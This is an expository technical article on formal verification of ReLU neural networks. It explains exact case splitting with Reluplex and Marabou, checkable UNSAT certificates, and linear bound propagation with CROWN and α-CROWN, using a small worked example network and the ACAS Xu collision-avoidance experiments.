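# Combining exact case splitting with linear and Jacobian bounds in neural network verification

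## The verification problem and the three tools

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network meets a stated requirement for every input in some region, or finding an input for which it fails. Testing can find a failure but can't prove that there are none, because even a tiny region holds infinitely many inputs, and a network that is right at one may be wrong at another right next to it. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) reproduces a dashboard photograph in which turning a single pixel green changes a network's reading of a traffic light from red to green. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that prototype networks for an aircraft collision avoidance system meet requirements over whole regions of inputs, such as always advising "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

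Methods for finding such proofs are either exact or approximate. Exact methods work through the on/off states of the network's neurons. Approximate methods propagate bounds on the outputs or their derivatives through the layers. Most current verifiers combine the two approaches.

### The query

A feedforward network computes its output layer by layer. Layer i takes the vector x⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ from the previous layer, computes z⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾x⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾ with a fixed weight matrix W⁽ⁱ⁾ and bias vector b⁽ⁱ⁾, then applies a nonlinear function to each entry. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is ReLU(t) = max(0, t). The output layer usually applies only the affine step (a linear map plus a constant).

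A verification query consists of a network f, a region X of inputs and a region Y of undesired outputs, in the notation of *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026). Linear inequalities normally describe both regions. The task is to determine whether some x in X has f(x) in Y. By convention, the answer is SAT if such an x, called a counterexample, exists, and UNSAT if none exists, in which case the property holds. Specifications in the field's annual contest also define counterexamples, as *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* explains (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). For an image classifier that should keep its label under small perturbations, X is a box around the image and Y is a union of sets, one for each wrong label the network might assign.

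One small network will serve as the example throughout. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

N(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), for x in the box [−1, 1]².

The property is N(x) ≤ 2.5 everywhere on the box, so the query asks for a point of the box with N(x) > 2.5. (Kwiatkowska and Zhang use the same first layer on the same box for their own worked examples, with more layers behind it.)

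### Phases, regions and the Jacobian

The graph of ReLU has two straight pieces, which correspond to a neuron's two ReLU phases. A neuron is active when its input is at least 0, and its output then equals its input. It is inactive when its input is below 0, and its output is then 0. An activation region is the set of all network inputs that produce a given combination of phases across the neurons.

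Inside one activation region all the nonlinearity disappears. Write D₁ for the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron of the first hidden layer and a 0 for each inactive one, and D₂ likewise for the second. On the region, applying ReLU to the first layer is the same as multiplying by D₁, so a network with two hidden layers becomes

f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

Everything on the right except x is constant. The network is therefore affine on the region, and its Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, is the constant product W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁. Multiplying W₁ by D₁ replaces the weight rows of inactive neurons with zeros, which is how *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) describes the operation for a single layer.

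Each region is also a convex set with flat sides. The condition "this first-layer neuron is active" is one linear inequality on x. Once the first-layer phases are fixed, the input of each second-layer neuron is affine in x, so its phase condition is again one linear inequality, and so on through the layers. A linear program, which optimises a linear function under linear inequalities, can therefore find the largest output on each region.

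For the running network, the Jacobian is the gradient d₁(1, 1) + d₂(1, −1), where d₁ and d₂ are the 0/1 phases of the two neurons. The lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ − x₂ = 0 are the diagonals of the square and cut it into four triangles that meet at the origin.

| Triangle | x₁ + x₂ neuron | x₁ − x₂ neuron | N(x) | Gradient | Largest N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| against the right edge | active | active | 2x₁ | (2, 0) | 2, all along x₁ = 1 |
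| against the top edge | active | inactive | x₁ + x₂ | (1, 1) | 2, at the corner (1, 1) |
| against the bottom edge | inactive | active | x₁ − x₂ | (1, −1) | 2, at the corner (1, −1) |
| against the left edge | inactive | inactive | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The true maximum is 2, so the property N ≤ 2.5 holds by a margin of 0.5 and the correct answer to the query is UNSAT. The partial derivative in x₁ takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and the one in x₂ takes −1, 0 and 1. N is continuous across the diagonals, but its gradient is undefined on them because it jumps from one triangle to the next.

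Boundaries bend in deeper layers. *Deep ReLU Programming* (2020) analyzes a network equivalent to this one with one more neuron on top, whose input is N(x) − 1. That neuron switches where N(x) = 1. This boundary is the vertical line x₁ = ½ inside the right-hand triangle, and it follows x₁ + x₂ = 1 above the triangle and x₁ − x₂ = 1 below it. Only seven of the three neurons' eight possible phase combinations occur. The eighth would need the new neuron to be active while the other two are inactive, but then N(x) = 0 and the new neuron's input is −1.

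### How many cases

Only unstable neurons need a case distinction. A neuron is stable if the computed bounds guarantee the same phase over the whole input region, and unstable if they allow both phases. In the running network, both neurons' inputs range from −2 to 2 on the box, so both neurons are unstable. On the smaller box where x₁ runs from 0.5 to 1 and x₂ from −0.5 to 0.5, neither input drops below 0, so both neurons are stable and N equals 2x₁ there.

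A stable neuron can count as unstable if the computed bounds are too loose. Suppose the network had one more neuron, with input N(x) − 2.5. That input never rises above −0.5, so the neuron is always inactive. A verifier that has computed an upper bound on N below 2.5 will count it as stable. With a looser bound, the verifier has to count it as unstable and may later split on it unnecessarily.

Each unstable neuron can be active or inactive, so k unstable neurons have up to 2ᵏ combinations, and each combination is a separate linear problem. The network in the running example has k = 2, and all four combinations occur. The collision avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied have 300 ReLU neurons each, so if all of them were unstable, there would be up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

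That figure is an upper bound, and real networks may have far fewer regions. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, give the exact number for one hidden layer of m neurons with n inputs and weights in general position. It is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(m, 0) to C(m, n), which equals 2ᵐ only when m is at most n. For deep networks with random weights, they derive an upper bound on the average number of regions per unit of input volume. This bound does not depend on depth and suggests a total of roughly mⁿ/n!, where m is now the number of neurons in the whole network. They also trained networks on images of handwritten digits and found that training had little effect on the number of regions in two-dimensional slices of the input space. For 300 neurons and five inputs, the formula gives about 2 × 10¹⁰ regions, which is far fewer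 than 2³⁰⁰ but still a lot of linear programs to solve. The result helps little with images, which often have hundreds of inputs or more, because the bound returns to 2ᵐ once the inputs outnumber the neurons.

### Why no shortcut is likely

Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A decision problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. The proof translates a 3-SAT formula into a network. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses by "and", and each clause joins three true/false variables or their negations by "or". Each variable becomes an input. Each clause becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), where q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values of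 its three entries. This is 1 if at least one entry is 1 and 0 if all are 0. The network then has a violating input exactly when the formula has a solution.

The claim was right, but the proof had two gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. First, network inputs are real numbers, so the construction has to force them to behave like 0 or 1. The original proof computed ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a very small ε and required the result to lie between 0 and ε, but x = 2ε gives 0 and so passes the test. Sälzer and Lange use ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ instead, which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. Second, Katz and colleagues used the violating input itself as the certificate, without showing that such an input can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange use the neurons' phases instead, because fixing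 a phase for every neuron leaves a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. The hard part is therefore choosing the phases, and verification takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit.

Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and one output. Froese, Grillo and Skutella prove hardness for every input region that contains an open set, so the difficulty comes from the ReLU layer rather than from an awkward choice of region. Strictly, finding a violation is NP-hard, while proving the property is coNP-hard. In practice, a single input is enough to show that a property is false, but researchers do not expect every true property to have a short proof.

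Exact verification can be hard even when a network has few inputs. With d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n neurons each, the number of regions grows at most like n to the power hd, so plain enumeration is feasible when h and d are both very small. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that enumeration is close to the best possible under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time. They also prove that computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. That constant is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input, and it depends on the largest Jacobian over all regions. Exact questions about derivatives are therefore no easier than questions about values. These hardness results are for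 the worst case, so some methods may still do well on the networks people actually build.

### SMT solvers

Exact verification borrows many of its methods from SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula about, say, real numbers has a solution. These solvers usually use the DPLL(T) architecture, which combines a Boolean search engine with a solver for one theory T, here linear arithmetic. Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Tinelli (2006) formalise it in *Solving SAT and SAT Modulo Theories*. A University of Washington course teaches the loop in four steps, which can be applied to the formula "x ≤ 1, and either x ≥ 2 or y ≥ 3". The program first replaces each inequality with a true/false variable, giving "p and (q or r)". The Boolean engine then proposes an assignment, perhaps p and q true, which the program translates back into x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 2. The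 theory solver finds these incompatible, so the program adds the clause "not both p and q", and the engine tries p and r instead. This works because x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 3 are compatible. A ReLU can be written in the same way, as an "either/or" between its two phases. Katz and colleagues point out that the naive encoding can make the engine enumerate all 2ⁿ combinations of phases for n neurons, and much of the later work tries to avoid this.

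### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time, though completeness does not limit how long that takes. For ReLU networks, a method can be both sound and complete by splitting every neuron into its two phases and solving the linear program in each case. Katz and colleagues use this argument to prove their own procedure complete. An incomplete method may answer "unknown", which is acceptable, whereas a wrong answer is not. The 2026 competition awarded 10 points for a correct verdict, none for "unknown" or a timeout, and −150 for an incorrect verdict.

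Proofs that a verifier is sound assume exact real arithmetic, but computers run networks in floating point and round at every step. Earlier editions of the competition allowed counterexamples to miss the constraints by a small tolerance, which in principle let two contradictory answers to one query both count as correct. Ladner and colleagues report that under the 2026 rules the submitted input must satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers recompute the output with a fixed software version. A counterexample whose recomputed output misses its constraints by no more than 10⁻⁴ still earns full points but can no longer be used to refute another tool's proof. They concede that cases very close to the boundary still depend on numerical detail. In the running example, N ≤ 2.5 holds with a margin of 0.5, which protects it from rounding errors. The property N ≤ 2 is also true but has no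 margin, so a rounding error could produce an apparent violation.

### What each tool gives

Exact solvers such as Reluplex return either SAT, with a counterexample, or UNSAT, but their search may grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons. Linear bound propagation, the method used by CROWN, quickly computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the outputs over the region. An upper bound of 2.5 or less on N would prove the property, while a higher one would be inconclusive. Jacobian bounds enclose every partial derivative over the region, which limits how fast, and sometimes in which direction, the output can change.

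## Exact solving by splitting ReLU cases

The simplest exact method solves one linear program for each combination of ReLU phases. The running network requires four programs, one for each triangle of the square. In the right-hand triangle, the program maximises 2x₁ subject to x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 and the limits of the box. The maximum is 2 in the right-hand, top and bottom triangles, and 0 in the left-hand triangle. No maximum exceeds 2.5, so the query is UNSAT.

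*An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) notes that this strategy always terminates but is usually slow, because the number of programs can grow exponentially. Practical exact solvers therefore delay splitting as long as possible.

### How Reluplex works

Reluplex, short for "ReLU with Simplex", extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Katz and colleagues represent each neuron by a pair of variables, b for its input and f for its output. The weights then give ordinary linear equations between the outputs of one layer and the inputs of the next. For the running network, the linear part of the query is

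b₁ = x₁ + x₂, b₂ = x₁ − x₂, y = f₁ + f₂,

with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, f₁ and f₂ at least 0, and y at least 2.5. Only the two conditions f₁ = ReLU(b₁) and f₂ = ReLU(b₂) are not linear.

The simplex method keeps a value for every variable and a table of equations, each expressing one "basic" variable in terms of the "non-basic" ones. It changes non-basic variables directly and computes the basic variables from the equations. When a basic variable is outside its bounds, the method swaps it with a non-basic variable from its equation (a pivot), then moves it back within its bounds. If no non-basic variable in the equation has room to move in the required direction, the linear constraints have no solution.

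Reluplex first uses these steps to bring every variable within its bounds. It then repairs pairs in which f differs from ReLU(b), either by changing f to ReLU(b) or by changing b to match f. If a repair pushes other variables out of bounds, Reluplex returns to the linear part.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The query is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at 0.

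1. The output is too small, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5. The output equals f₁ + f₂, so Reluplex raises f₁ to 0.5 too.
2. Now f₁ is 0.5 but b₁ is still 0. Reluplex repairs the pair by raising b₁ to 0.5.
3. The equation b₁ = x then forces x up to 0.5.
4. The equation b₂ = −x forces b₂ down to −0.5. Its partner f₂ is already 0, as it should be.

Every constraint now holds, so the query is SAT with x = 0.5, and Reluplex has not split on either neuron.

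Repairs don't always converge like this. Reluplex splits on a neuron only after repairing its pair five times, a threshold that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. The split creates one subproblem with b ≥ 0 and another with b ≤ 0.

Bound tightening removes many of the remaining splits. Each equation in the table limits the value of its basic variable. To find the largest possible value, the solver sets every variable with a positive coefficient to its upper bound and every variable with a negative coefficient to its lower bound. If b or f must be positive under the new bounds, the neuron is active and needs no split.

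In the running network, this reasoning answers the whole query. A counterexample needs y = f₁ + f₂ ≥ 2.5. Since b₁ and b₂ are at most 2, each output is also at most 2, so the other must be at least 0.5. Both neurons must therefore be active in any counterexample, even though both are unstable over the full box. Then y = b₁ + b₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2 and contradicts y ≥ 2.5.

A contradiction after several splits may depend on only a few of them. If Reluplex has made eight nested splits and finds that the fifth caused the contradiction, it can undo the last three at once. Later verifiers also record the combination of phases that caused the contradiction as a conflict clause, so they can avoid it elsewhere in the search.

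### The aircraft experiment of 2017

Before Reluplex, dedicated tools had verified only very small networks, for example with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An array of 45 networks, taking up less than 3 MB, could replace the system's original lookup table of more than 2 GB. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs score the possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

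The Reluplex paper first compared its solver with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries that all had solutions, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three within a second each and timed out on the rest. According to its logs, Gurobi was fast when it could avoid case splitting and timed out otherwise.

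The main experiment covered ten properties and produced these results:

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours, excluding timeouts | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold if the intruder is distant and slow | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 109.6 | 1,522,384 |
| 2: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory in similar conditions | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23.0 | 372,903 |
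| 3: no "clear of conflict" with the intruder directly ahead | 42 | all proved | 7.8 | 52,080 |
| 4: the same advisory ruled out in another case with the intruder directly ahead | 42 | all proved | 3.5 | 23,940 |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10: consistent advice in a particular region | 1 each | all proved | 88.7 | 922,932 |
| 7: no strong turn at large vertical separation | 1 | timeout | – | – |
| 8: only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" after a "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11.1 | 116,697 |

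Of the 171 network-property pairs, Reluplex proved the property for 130, found counterexamples for 36 and timed out on 5. The completed runs took about ten days in total. The violations of property 2 were acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory. The counterexample to property 8 was more useful because it confirmed a disagreement between the network and the original lookup table that simulations had already suggested.

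The search trees were large but far smaller than the worst case. The average maximum depth of nested splits ranged from 21 to 69, depending on the property, although each network has 300 neurons. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough for bound tightening to fix the phases of all the others.

### What Marabou changed

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex, but its core has since changed considerably. It used to split into the active phase by adding the equation f = b, which forces the simplex engine to recompute its table. The version described in *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) instead introduces a variable a = f − b at the start, with a ≥ 0. The active phase is then a ≤ 0 and the inactive phase is f ≤ 0, so each split changes only one bound. This cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half, and the solver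 no longer has to save the whole table at every split.

Marabou also replaced Reluplex's repair procedure. Changing a neuron's input b to match its output f can break the linear constraints, and restoring those can break the ReLU relation between b and f again, so the solver may keep repeating these repairs until it splits the ReLU into cases. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022) proposed DeepSoI in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*. It keeps the linear constraints satisfied throughout and measures how far the neurons are from obeying the ReLU rule.

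DeepSoI starts from a linear relaxation, which replaces f = ReLU(b) with the inequalities f ≥ 0, f ≥ b and an upper limit on f. A neuron's error is the smaller of f − b, which is 0 when the neuron behaves as an active one should, and f, which is 0 when it behaves as an inactive one should. The sum of infeasibilities adds these errors over all neurons. It can't be negative, and it is 0 only if every neuron satisfies f = ReLU(b), in which case the solver has found a real counterexample.

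The sum is nonlinear because each term is the smaller of two expressions, so DeepSoI picks one expression for each neuron and minimises the resulting sum with a linear program. If the minimum is above 0, it switches the expression for one randomly chosen neuron and solves again. It always keeps the switch if the minimum falls. If the minimum rises by Δ, it keeps the switch with probability exp(−βΔ), where β is a fixed parameter, so that the search can escape from choices that no single switch improves.

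For the running network with y ≥ 2.5, the four choices give minima of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5. None is 0, so there is no counterexample. Random search can't prove that no solution exists unless it tries every choice, which is impossible for a large network. Marabou therefore runs DeepSoI inside the full case-splitting search. In the 2022 experiments, it stopped the random search on a subproblem after two rejected switches and split on the neuron whose switches had recently changed the minimum most.

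Those experiments used 990 queries on image and aircraft-taxiing networks with 512 to 5,196 ReLU neurons, and allowed an hour of processor time per query. Case splitting with ordinary linear programs solved 463 queries. Adding DeepSoI with the same rule for choosing splits raised the total to 711, and the new rule raised it to 730. A mixed-integer encoding, which represents each phase by a 0/1 variable, solved 673 and did better on some of the smaller networks. Wu and colleagues also compared DeepSoI with ERAN, a verifier that computes bounds before calling Gurobi. ERAN solved more queries when the time limit was under 30 seconds, probably because DeepSoI spends longer on each subproblem before splitting. When each verifier ran on two threads, DeepSoI's main advantage was on queries that had counterexamples.

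The redesign as a whole made Marabou 2.0 at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 of 745 queries from four applications, and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 MB to 57 MB. Marabou 2.0 came second overall in the 2023 verification competition and first among the tools that ran only on CPUs.

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) added conflict clauses to Marabou in *Proof-Driven Clause Learning in Neural Network Verification*, and Elsaleh and colleagues reuse these clauses across related queries. Shmuel and Katz (2026) tightened Marabou's bounds in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* with inequalities that each involve several neurons, but only for a small selection of neurons. On networks that classify handwritten digits, their version solved 49% more queries than the base version and took 17% less time. Isac and colleagues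 say current verifiers can handle networks with up to hundreds of thousands of neurons, while modern networks often have millions.

### Certificates and checkable proofs

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. An UNSAT verdict is harder to trust because it may depend on thousands of linear programs solved inside a large piece of software. Farkas' lemma provides a short certificate for each infeasible program. It states that a system of linear inequalities Ax ≤ c has no solution exactly when there are non-negative multipliers λ with λᵀA = 0 and λᵀc < 0. Multiplying each inequality by its multiplier and adding the results gives 0 ≤ λᵀc, which is a contradiction because λᵀc is negative.

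When both neurons of the running network are active, a counterexample must satisfy 2x₁ ≥ 2.5, which is equivalent to −2x₁ ≤ −2.5. The box also requires x₁ ≤ 1. Adding twice this bound to −2x₁ ≤ −2.5 gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −0.5, so this case contains no counterexample. The pair of multipliers (1, 2) is the certificate.

Checking such a certificate requires only multiplication and addition. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the checking time grows linearly with the number of nonzero entries in A and the length of the numbers. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) states that an infeasible problem in d dimensions always has a certificate that uses at most d + 1 inequalities.

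To prove a whole query UNSAT, the verifier arranges its certificates in a tree with the same shape as its search. Each branching point records a split, and each leaf holds a certificate for one linear problem. Full enumeration of the running network gives four leaves:

| x₁ + x₂ neuron | x₁ − x₂ neuron | A counterexample needs | Limits of the box used | Multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
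| active | active | 2x₁ ≥ 2.5 | x₁ ≤ 1 | 1, 2 | 0 ≤ −0.5 |
| active | inactive | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2.5 | x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 ≤ −0.5 |
| inactive | active | x₁ − x₂ ≥ 2.5 | x₁ ≤ 1, −x₂ ≤ 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 ≤ −0.5 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 ≥ 2.5 | none | 1 | 0 ≤ −2.5 |

A separate program can check that every split covers both phases and that every leaf ends in a contradiction. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose its splits or found its multipliers.

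Marabou uses a version of the lemma for equations with bounded variables. Its certificate combines the equations into a single equation that no values within the bounds can satisfy. The solver builds these certificates as it runs. For each variable, it keeps one vector for the upper bound and one for the lower, and updates them during bound tightening, as *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) explains.

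Adding up linear inequalities cannot justify steps that use the ReLU rule, such as concluding f₁ ≤ 2 from b₁ ≤ 2. The tree stores each such step as a lemma, with a certificate for the bound it starts from. Lemmas can replace splits altogether. Isac and colleagues give a small example in which two lemmas reduce the proof to a single node, and the bound-tightening argument for the running network would also reduce its proof to one node.

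*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) reports that recording these proofs in Marabou added 5.7% to the running time on average. Checking a proof took 66.5% less time on average than solving the query. On the ACAS Xu benchmarks, Marabou produced certificates for 113 of 180 queries, with more than 1.46 million leaves in total. Wu and colleagues report that Marabou's own checker confirmed over 99.99% of the leaves and a trusted SMT solver confirmed the rest.

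The result is then only as reliable as the checker. Marabou's built-in checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out, so rounding can affect it too. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents Imarabou, an alternative checker written in Imandra, a system for both running programs and proving them correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes Imarabou as the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

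In the 2022 implementation, Marabou simplified the query before it began recording the proof, so even a perfect checker could not verify that stage. In 2024, proof production still did not work with the parallel solving mode. Proofs can also become very large because their size depends on the number of splits. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this number can be exponential in the number of neurons.

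### Where exact splitting struggles

Exponential growth is the main limit on solving too. Katz and colleagues tested whether one ACAS Xu network keeps the same advisory throughout a box around a given input. At one test point, the proof took 6 seconds when each input could vary by 0.01 in either direction. It took 221 seconds for 0.025, 1,331 seconds for 0.05 and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) for 0.1. A larger box generally leaves more neurons unstable. Bounds computed before the search can reduce the number of unstable neurons, but the worst-case solving time is still exponential in the number that remain.

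Linear programs are also poorly suited to GPUs, which are fastest when they apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Simplex performs a sequence of pivots, each depending on the one before, and different subproblems usually need different sequences. A large network can require millions of pivots. In 2024, Marabou's developers still listed GPU support as future work, and they planned it for bound propagation rather than the simplex engine.

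Case splitting also needs piecewise linear activation functions. It extends easily to the maximum of several inputs or to the sign function, which is −1 for negative inputs and 1 otherwise. Amir and colleagues added the sign function to Marabou by splitting its input b and output f into two cases, b ≥ 0 with f = 1 and b ≤ −ε with f = −1, where ε is a small positive constant. Smooth functions such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent aren't piecewise linear, so no finite number of splits turns them into exact linear problems. Marabou 2.0 bounds these two functions with linear inequalities and adds more whenever a proposed solution doesn't lie on the true curve. Solvers such as dReal work with the nonlinear formulas directly, but only up to a chosen numerical tolerance.

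## Linear bound propagation

Bound propagation computes guaranteed bounds layer by layer, mostly by multiplying matrices, and ends with an interval that contains every output the network can produce on the input region. It solves no linear programs, whereas an exact solver may need to solve thousands to answer one query.

### Interval propagation

The simplest version keeps two numbers for each neuron, a lower and an upper bound. Suppose a layer computes z = Wx + b and the entries of x lie between the vectors l and u. Let W⁺ be W with its negative entries set to 0, and W⁻ be W with its positive entries set to 0. Then

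W⁺l + W⁻u + b ≤ z ≤ W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

ReLU never decreases, so a neuron whose input lies between l and u has an output between max(0, l) and max(0, u). These outputs are the inputs of the next layer, and the calculation repeats.

In the running example, both hidden neurons have inputs between −2 and 2, so their outputs lie between 0 and 2, and interval propagation bounds N between 0 and 4. The true maximum is 2. The first neuron outputs 2 only at the corner (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1), but interval propagation does not track how each neuron depends on the network's inputs, so it adds the two maxima as if they could occur together.

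### Lines above and below each ReLU

CROWN keeps that dependence by bounding each neuron with affine functions instead of numbers. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, and an equivalent method goes by the name DeepPoly. A stable neuron needs no approximation, since ReLU is a single straight line over its interval. For an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, CROWN uses

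αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α from 0 to 1 keeps it on or below the graph. Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 if u is at least |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the graph.

With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is z/2 + 1. Applying it to both neurons of the running network gives

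N ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The two x₂ terms cancel, and this lowers the bound from 4 to 3. It's still above 2.5, so CROWN can't prove the property.

The approach also covers the smooth functions that exact case splitting can't handle. The sigmoid, for example, curves upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. On an interval of negative inputs, the straight line between the endpoints lies above the curve and any tangent lies below it. On positive inputs, the tangent lies above and the line between the endpoints lies below. If the interval contains 0, CROWN uses a line through each endpoint that is tangent to the curve on the other side of 0, and finds the tangent points by binary search. Zhang and colleagues report that such functions added only about 20% to the running time. Later work uses the same idea to bound a network's derivatives.

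### Substituting backwards

In a deeper network, CROWN starts at the output and works back to the input. To find an upper bound, it proceeds as follows:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, plus a constant.
2. Replace each neuron's output with one of its two lines. A positive weight takes the upper line. A negative weight takes the lower line, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality.
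3. Replace each neuron's input with its exact formula in terms of the previous layer's outputs, and collect the terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.

For a lower bound, the choice of lines in step 2 is reversed. In both cases, the choice depends on the signs of the collected weights, which may differ from the signs in the network's own weight matrices.

The result is an affine function a·x + c of the inputs. Its minimum over a box can be found without a solver by setting each input with a positive coefficient to its lower limit and each input with a negative coefficient to its upper limit. For inputs within Euclidean distance ε of a point x₀, Zhang and colleagues give the minimum as a·x₀ + c − ε‖a‖, where ‖a‖ is the length of a.

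A verifier can handle a property that compares two outputs, such as y₁ ≤ y₂, by appending a linear layer that computes y₁ − y₂. CROWN then bounds the difference directly, so terms common to both outputs can cancel.

The running network has only positive output weights, so its upper bound never uses a lower line. Changing one sign gives ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), whose true maximum on the box is 2. The first neuron takes its upper line and the second its lower line:

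(x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 − α(x₁ − x₂).

Zhang and colleagues' rule sets α = 1 here, and the expression then reaches 3 at the corner (−1, 1). With α = ½, it simplifies to x₂ + 1, which is at most 2.

### Tuning the slopes

α-CROWN searches for good slopes instead of fixing them by a rule. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Fast and Complete*. Write L(x, α) for the affine lower bound that the backward pass produces with slopes α, and U(x, α) for the upper bound. α-CROWN then looks for

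max over α of min over x of L(x, α), and min over α of max over x of U(x, α).

The closed formula above solves the inner problem, so the method only has to search over the slopes. It starts from CROWN's slopes, runs the backward pass, computes how the bound changes with each slope, and moves the slopes a small step in the direction that tightens the bound. If a slope leaves the range from 0 to 1, the method resets it to the nearest end. In the example with the changed sign, the bound is 1 + 2α for α above ½ and 2 for α below it, so the steps reduce α from 1 until the bound reaches 2. Every slope in the range gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any time.

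The two searches usually need different slopes. For the original running network, α = 1 gives the lower bound N ≥ 2x₁ ≥ −2, which is looser than the bound N ≥ 0 from interval propagation. Tuning lowers both slopes to 0 and recovers N ≥ 0.

CROWN needs the bounds l and u of every hidden neuron before it can draw any lines. Interval propagation gives exact bounds for the first layer. For each deeper neuron, CROWN runs a separate backward pass that treats the neuron as the output. With m layers of n neurons each, the total work is proportional to m²n³.

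These intermediate bounds usually matter more than the slopes. They determine which neurons are treated as unstable, and they fix the upper line, whose slope cannot be tuned. The triangle between the upper line and the graph has area |l|u/2, which grows quickly as the interval widens. If the only known bounds on the two hidden inputs of the running network were −3 and 3, each upper line would be z/2 + 1.5, and the bound on N would be 4, no better than interval propagation. In a deep network, looser bounds also widen the intervals of every later layer.

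α-CROWN can therefore tune the slopes of the intermediate passes as well. Xu and colleagues found that this sometimes gives tighter bounds than a linear program, which has to keep the intermediate bounds fixed.

### Why the bound stays at 3

Tuning can't improve the upper bound of 3 on the running network, because no lower line appears in it. A linear program over the same relaxations also gives 3. For a neuron with input z and output f, it uses both lower limits, f ≥ 0 and f ≥ z, together with the upper line f ≤ z/2 + 1. These three inequalities enclose a triangle. At the point x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, both neurons have input 1 and a real output of 1, but the triangles allow each an output of 1.5, for a total of 3. The total can't exceed 3, because adding the two upper lines gives x₁ + 2 again.

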